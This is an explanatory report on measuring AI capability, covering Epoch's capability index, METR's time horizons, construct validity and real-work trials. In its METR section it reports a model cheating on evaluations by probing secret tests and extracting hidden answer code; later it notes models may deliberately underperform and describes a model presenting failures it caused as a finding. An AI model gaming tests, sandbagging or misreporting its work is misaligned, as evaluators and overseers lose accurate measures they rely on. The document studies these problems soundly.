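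This gives a profile of demands for each question and a profile of abilities for each model, which together predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. The predictions were better than those of programs trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. Each level on the scale also has a written description, whereas an ECI of 160 has to be translated into scores on particular tests, and adding a new model doesn't change the scale. However, the results depend on whether the 18 guides cover what matters and whether the language model applies them correctly. Leaked questions are a problem for this method too, because a model that has memorised the answer to a demanding question will seem to have the ability it requires.

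### Errors that averaging does not remove

Combining benchmarks works best against errors that are unrelated from one test to the next, such as an unlucky selection of questions, a faulty grader or an awkward answer format. Say each of $n$ tests places a model on the scale with an error whose standard deviation is $s$, and the errors on any two tests have a correlation of $r$. The standard deviation of the average error is

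$$s\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}.$$

If $s$ is 8 points and the errors are unrelated, 16 tests reduce the error to 2 points. If $r$ is 0.25, 16 tests reduce it only to 4.4 points, and adding more tests cannot bring it below 4. The ECI gives more weight to informative tests, so its arithmetic is more complicated, but the same limit applies.

The published intervals may also be too narrow because the index treats each benchmark as separate evidence. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice. The index has two entries each for ARC-AGI and OSWorld, and four for FrontierMath, although if a model has taken both versions of a FrontierMath test, only its score on the newer version counts.

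Selective reporting is another source of related errors, since a developer may publish only the tests on which its model did well. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its *FAQ* and says it limits the bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

Contamination of a single benchmark is fairly easy to notice on a joint scale. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, so a score of 95% would stand out. Tuning that helps on every benchmark is harder to catch. Suppose a developer's practice material raises a model's results on every benchmark by as much as $t$ extra points of capability would. The model's expected score on each benchmark is then $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m + t - D_b))$, exactly the same as for a model with a true capability of $C_m + t$. The index therefore can't distinguish the two models, and adding more benchmarks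 of the same kind only narrows the interval around the higher estimate.

Epoch AI mentions evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the gap between those models and closed ones is larger than the index shows. The index's trend over time would have about the right slope if every developer had always tuned equally hard, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that newer models had been trained more for MMLU and GSM8K, which are both in the index. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from better test preparation.

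Calculating the index twice, once from public benchmarks and once from tests whose questions developers have never had access to, would be a partial check. A model that scored higher on the public version would probably have gained more from tuning than the two anchor models. If the anchors had gained just as much, the two versions would agree and the shared inflation would remain hidden.

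## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues compared with their own scale, express capability in terms of the time a skilled person needs for a task, a more familiar unit than index points. The main figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this idea. AI agents seemed to fail mainly because they struggled to string many actions together, rather than because they lacked the skill for any single step. Longer tasks usually take more steps, so the time a person needs should be a fair guide to how hard a task is for a model.

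### From tasks to a time horizon

METR first collects tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the set it adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to building a working program, and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then times people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the length is $\sqrt{1 \times 4}$, or two hours. Nguyen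 and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four attempts on a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model on all the tasks in the main set, usually six or eight times each. METR uses both software and staff to look for runs in which the model cheated, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

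Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In the notation of a METR research note from March 2026, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$ is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. The fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. It gives each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Solving for $t$ gives the length of task at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability $p$:

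$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall 16-fold as the length rises 16-fold, so the slope $\beta$ is 1. The 50% horizon is the geometric mean of the two lengths, $\sqrt{0.5 \times 8}$, or two hours, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 30 minutes. For a one-hour task the curve predicts odds of 2 to 1, a success rate of 67%. If another model had the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

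METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing a random selection of its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for how long the model can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour.

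METR compares the people in its task-length measure to a new hire or a freelancer with no knowledge of the project, because its tasks leave out the earlier conversations and familiar code that an employee would draw on. Someone who knew the project might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of a given length, but its chance of success can vary widely between those tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model's chance of completing a particular two-hour task may therefore be close to 0% or 100%.

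A model also can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. The horizon does not measure what share of jobs a model could do, since most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

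### Estimates and growth rates

These are some of METR's estimates on Time Horizon 1.1. The first five come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
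| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. The doubling time on the new tasks was shorter for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

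Some of the apparent speed of progress depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Changes like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and concedes that it had no strict rule for selecting them.

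### Why single estimates are imprecise

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Even measured times are rough. By METR's calculation, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise probably inflates the best models' horizons, which depend heavily on the tasks that appear longest. Those tasks are more likely than others to have overestimated lengths. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

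Another bias instead lowers the estimated horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Multiplying this correction by a 30% reduction for noise would change a horizon by between −10% and +3%, although nobody has shown that the two corrections can be combined this way.

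The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and a logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. A few of them therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

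A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. The fitting procedure penalised steep slopes, so all the curves were slightly too shallow. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The first five figures in the table predate the correction.

A handful of tasks can change the result for one model. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but barely changes most other models' horizons. The drop comes almost entirely from the five AI research problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. That would be consistent with contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at the kind of optimisation RE-Bench requires,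 and suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

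Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult. The chart puts a rise from three minutes to 30 on a par with a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$, shared by all 26 models in their data:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

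Here $p_j(t)$ is model $j$'s chance of success on tasks of length $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is its ability. The estimated $f$ is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. A small improvement in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from four minutes to 15. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

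### Running out of hard tasks

None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. A model that solves nearly all of them fails too rarely to show the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The next month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

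METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. Its own tests could not support this conclusion alone, so METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Cheating caused a different problem when METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, and it detected this at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

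METR concluded that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which five succeed honestly, three pass by cheating and two fail. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding odds of success are 1, 2.5 and 4. If the odds changed in the same proportion on tasks of every length, and the slope were 1, the longest of the three horizons would be four times the shortest.

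Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. METR also thinks the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on how much public models could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

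The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, citing The Information. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year.

Progress on this measure has been at the fast end of what Cotra expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, which is about a working week. The comparison with her prediction is loose because METR has since changed the tasks.

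The longer tasks reduce one of the old set's two weaknesses, but most of the human times in the new set are still estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each of dozens of tasks would be very expensive, and some of the professionals would fail.

METR also wanted to test judgement, which matters in research but is hard to score automatically. It had begun in September, when it gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. In the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

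In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The two accounts are compatible if a design could reach METR's bar without being one its researchers would use.

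There are too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier questioned the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### Objections and METR's replies

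Critics object that a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to other kinds of work, and METR agrees that a horizon applies only to tasks like those used to measure it. METR examined nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar growth rates but very different horizons. The growth rate measured on software tasks may therefore apply to other fields, though the horizon itself does not. Across all economically valuable tasks, METR expects a single model's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude.

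A success rate of 50% is too low for many purposes. If nobody can easily check the result, a user may need 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. In the example with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the formula puts the 99% horizon at 120/99 minutes, or about 73 seconds. Faulty tasks would also have a much larger effect. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their scoring programs, no model could reach 99% overall. METR does publish 80% horizons, which have grown at much the same rate as the 50% ones, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. The similar growth is a reason to trust the trend, but a user can't work out from it how long a task they can safely hand over today.

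The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear goals, need no background knowledge and are scored automatically, whereas real work is often vague and depends on colleagues. METR's own findings support this. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks, and in later research their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

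Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's AI use. According to Faisal, Naam's 80% horizons for this work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, which would be roughly nine and six hours.

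Those longer figures come from converting models' scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, so errors in the conversion add to any real difference between tidy tasks and office work. Employees may also give AI the jobs they expect to be difficult, or judge its work more strictly than a scoring program would. Still, a factor of 30 or 40 is large, and OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original set.

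## What a score does and does not show about capability

People often conclude more from a score than it can support. Suppose a model solves 900 of the 1,000 problems in a school mathematics test. A reader could take this as evidence for any of the claims below, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This score under these settings | The model solved 900 of these problems with this prompt | A record of the model version, settings and marking, so that others can repeat the run |
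| Similar scores on new tasks of the same kind | It would solve about 90% of new problems from the same source | Problems drawn at random from that source, and a check for contamination |
| A general ability | It is good at mathematical reasoning | Agreement with tests of the same ability that use other formats and content, and less agreement with tests of other abilities |
| A particular inner method | It works answers out instead of recognising familiar patterns | Tasks on which the two methods give different answers, or evidence from inside the model |
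| Useful work in practice | It can do a bookkeeper's calculations | Trials on real jobs, judged by the standards of people who would use the results |

A stronger claim does not always depend on the ones above it. A bookkeeper can find a model useful whatever its inner method.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability or by requiring something else. For example, a mathematics test made of long English sentences also tests reading.

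Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six major conferences, published up to 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A group of 29 experts recorded the ability each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the conclusions drawn from it. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer.

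| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with people's | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
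| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were for concepts that people define in conflicting ways, such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks with the same word in their titles may measure different things.

Even the modest claim that a model would do as well on new tasks of the same kind has a statistical guarantee only when the held-out test tasks are drawn at random. Just 7.0% of the benchmarks relied on random selection alone. Bean and colleagues give the AIME competition as an example. AIME bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

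Another common fault is testing an unrelated skill as well. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed format, such as JSON, and a model can get the format wrong even when its answer is correct. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately or letting the model try again.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But if statistical testing were widespread, only very large coding errors could produce a figure as low as 16.0%.

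### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Psychologists have long disagreed about what validity is. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts and asks which one suits language models.

According to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid if the ability exists and differences in the ability cause differences in the scores. A thermometer clearly meets this definition because heat makes the liquid in it expand. To show that a reasoning test meets it, researchers would have to identify a reasoning ability inside the model and show that it produces the answers. They have found internal mechanisms for doing addition and for representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben considers the evidence for anything as broad as reasoning fragmentary.

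For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. A bank that wants a model to check loan applications would write down every step from "it scored 90%" to "it can check our applications", then find support for each one. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity extremely broad, since Messick included the ethical consequences of using a score, and that it does little to help define reasoning.

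Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They defined an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations between abilities and observable results. For people, the best-supported network is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom. If the theory is right, people who do well on a reasoning test should also tend to do well on working memory tests, so a new reasoning test is suspect if its scores do not follow that pattern.

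Borsboom doubted that relations of this kind could determine the meaning of many psychological terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may have been too simple because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to give a model more tests.

A bigger difficulty is that the network describes people. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people, but would start from the human theory because readers understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense. If models' reasoning scores turned out to be unrelated to their memory scores, the correlations would not show whether the test was bad or models' abilities were organised differently from ours.

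The choice of account depends partly on the claim. The bank needs only a chain of inferences, but anyone who says that a model "can reason" needs something like a network to define that ability. A claim about the model's inner method is a claim about causes. Freiesleben notes that some researchers treat the three accounts as complementary, and that Kane himself thought theoretical abilities usually need a network.

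### Separating ability from size

Correlations between tests are harder to interpret for models than for people. Almost any two test scores are correlated across language models because larger models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size is correlated with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that differences in model size have undermined earlier attempts to extract abilities from benchmark scores. When researchers apply the statistics of human intelligence testing to models, they find one dominant factor, which is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues used to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, have the same problem. They also ignore measurement error, so the abilities they extract fit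 the quirks of the particular tests.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size and ability in separate equations. In simplified form,

$$C_{mk} = \gamma_k \log S_m + u_{mk}, \qquad \text{score}(m,b) = g_b(C_{m1}, C_{m2}, \ldots) + e_{mb}.$$

Here $S_m$ is the number of parameters in model $m$, $C_{mk}$ is its level of ability $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that ability grows with size. The term $u_{mk}$ is the part of the ability that size does not explain, so two models of equal size can differ in ability. The function $g_b$ turns the abilities into an expected score on test $b$, and $e_{mb}$ is measurement error, which can account for a lucky score.

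Kearns fitted this statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The dominant factor disappeared, and the fit was better than that of the usual factor analysis by measures that penalise complexity. Its ability estimates also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the scaling-law method did. This is evidence that the estimates capture something beyond the original tests, though whether to call one of them "reasoning" is still a matter of judgement. The method also requires each language model's parameter count, which OpenAI, for example, withheld for GPT-4.

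Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a recent example of differences that one general score can hide. GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index at the time, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led the software engineering index, 167 to 164.

### Why a success and a failure are not equal evidence

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, which is what the speaker knows about a language, from performance, which includes slips of the tongue and sentences too long to keep track of. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), arguing that people and machines often get different results on a test because they take it under different conditions.

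Firestone's examples come from image recognition. Researchers can make images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a program confidently labels as some object. The program has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call the image a meaningless pattern. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone limited people to the program's labels, people chose the same label as the program more often than chance would predict. So part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the rules of the test.

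Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind found a similar problem in a language test in 2022. Earlier studies had concluded that models handle nested sentences less reliably than people do, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had.

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a definition in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because a model need not have intentions in the human sense. On this definition, a failure is evidence that the model lacks a capability only if the prompt and settings got it to attempt the task properly.

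Definitions of this kind face an old objection from the philosophy of action. Keith Lehrer imagined someone so horrified by red sweets that he cannot bring himself to take one. He would succeed if he tried, but it seems wrong to say that he can take one. A model whose training has made it refuse every question about explosives is in a similar position. A safety tester should probably still count the capability, because someone might remove the refusals with further training, but the capability would be of little use to a customer who needs the answers.

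Probability theory shows how much less we learn from a failure. Before a test, a tester has some odds that a model has a capability. Each result changes them:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{capable})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not capable})}.$$

On a task such as repairing a difficult program, a capable model might succeed 70% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and an incapable one 1% of the time by luck. A success then multiplies by 70 the odds that the model is capable, and a failure divides them by 3.3. If the tester initially thought the model was 50% likely to be capable, one success raises that probability to about 99%, but one failure lowers it only to 23%.

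Success and failure become almost equally strong evidence about capability if lucky guesses are common. On a question with four options, an incapable model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If a capable model is right 70% of the time, a success raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 74%, and a failure lowers it from 50% to 29%.

Repeating a failed test may not help much. If ten failures at the programming task were independent, they would reduce the probability that the model has the capability to less than 1 in 100,000. But if there is a one-in-five chance that something in the set-up, such as an unclear prompt or a missing tool, would make even a capable model fail every time, ten failures leave that probability at about 18%. Another thousand failures with the same set-up would not rule the capability out. To learn more, the tester has to change the prompt,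 the tools or the scaffold. Some models may also deliberately underperform, which further weakens failure as evidence that they lack a capability.

Claims about reliability, unlike claims about capability, are easier to disprove than to confirm. One wrong dose disproves the claim that a model never makes mistakes about doses, but 1,000 correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%.

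### Right answers by the wrong method

A success is good evidence that a model can do a task, but it may not show how the model does it. The philosopher Ned Block made an extreme version of this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies in conversation, whatever the other person says.

Block imagined a judge who types messages to a machine for an hour. Two parties can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence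 in its replies would belong to the programmers.

No such machine could physically exist. If English carries about one bit of information per character, there are roughly $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, sensible texts 1,000 characters long, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block answered that he was attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, replied in 2007 that size matters if the test is meant as evidence. Any machine of realistic size that passes a long conversation test must be using a more compact method than looking up whole conversations.

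Shieber's reply works for open-ended conversation but not for a fixed benchmark, because a table of the answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions would fit easily on a phone. Block's machine is therefore a fairly good model of a system that has memorised a public test, though a poor model of a chatbot that handles whatever users type.

For many purposes, it is enough that a score predicts what the model will do next, which psychologists call predictive validity. People used thermometers successfully for well over a century before physicists settled what heat is. Similarly, a company whose documents closely resemble the ones in a test can rely on the score without a theory of understanding.

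Researchers can check predictions only on the kinds of cases they have. Anyone who had talked to Block's machine for 59 minutes would predict another sensible reply, and would be right until the hour was up, when the machine would run out of replies. Knowing how the machine worked would have shown where the prediction would fail. Such knowledge matters most when people use a model for something new.

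Testers can get some evidence about a model's methods from outside by finding tasks on which different methods give different answers. Zimmerman and colleagues designed their invented languages for this purpose. A model that relied only on which words usually occur together would tend to break the languages' rules. The researchers collected 50 outputs per model for each rule and needed only some clear successes, because they aimed to refute the view that models can do nothing beyond superficial pattern matching. They add that such successes do not prove understanding in the human sense.

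### Potemkin understanding

Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan took the opposite approach in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), looking for failures where a person would be expected to succeed. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They begin with why exams work for people. Let $f(x)$ be someone's judgement on whether $x$ is an example of a concept, let $f^*$ be the correct judgement, and let $F_h$ be the set of all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone set" if

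$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must have understood the whole concept. A short exam is enough to show this because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. If a model's misunderstandings fall outside $F_h$, it can answer every question in $S$ correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls such an error a potemkin.

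The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They also had to recognise examples of the concepts, write their own and edit others. The potemkin rate, which measures failure on these tasks after a correct definition, was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

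The rate of 0.55 means that the models misjudged about 27.5% of the examples, not 55%. The researchers scaled the rate so that 1 means guessing, and guessing is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question. An error rate of about 27.5% is still high for models that had just given the right definition.

A common reply is that people can also state a definition without being able to use it. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one in a simple game. If so, the results show only that reciting a definition is a poor test, for people as well as models, of the ability to use it. Firestone's point about performance also applies. GPT-4o recognized that its own word did not rhyme, so it had at least some of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while writing. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

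These objections weaken the claim that models misunderstand things in ways no human would, but they do not justify inferring from a correct definition that a model grasps the concept. To support that inference, a test has to make the model use the concept in several ways, including ways that rarely appear in textbooks.

### Checks against real work

The strongest claim in the table is that a model can do useful work. Some benchmarks try to test this more directly by having professionals write the tasks. In APEX-Agents, the tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the model works among files and applications, many of them irrelevant to the task. But the makers used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

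Epoch AI tried a more direct check by testing models on its own staff's work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

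The evaluators counted a score of 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The score also does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. In general, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

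None of the six models that Hong reports on met the employee standard in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders on the Epoch index. A record score on the index therefore does not mean that a model can take over a job, even at the organisation that publishes the index.

The trial covers a few tasks at one organisation, and the choice of tasks makes failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the staff keep removing tasks that models can do, models will always fall short on the tasks that remain. An estimate of how much of the work AI can do has to count the removed tasks too.

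Research ability is even harder to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test compares models with only one successful human invention, which most human researchers might not have matched either.

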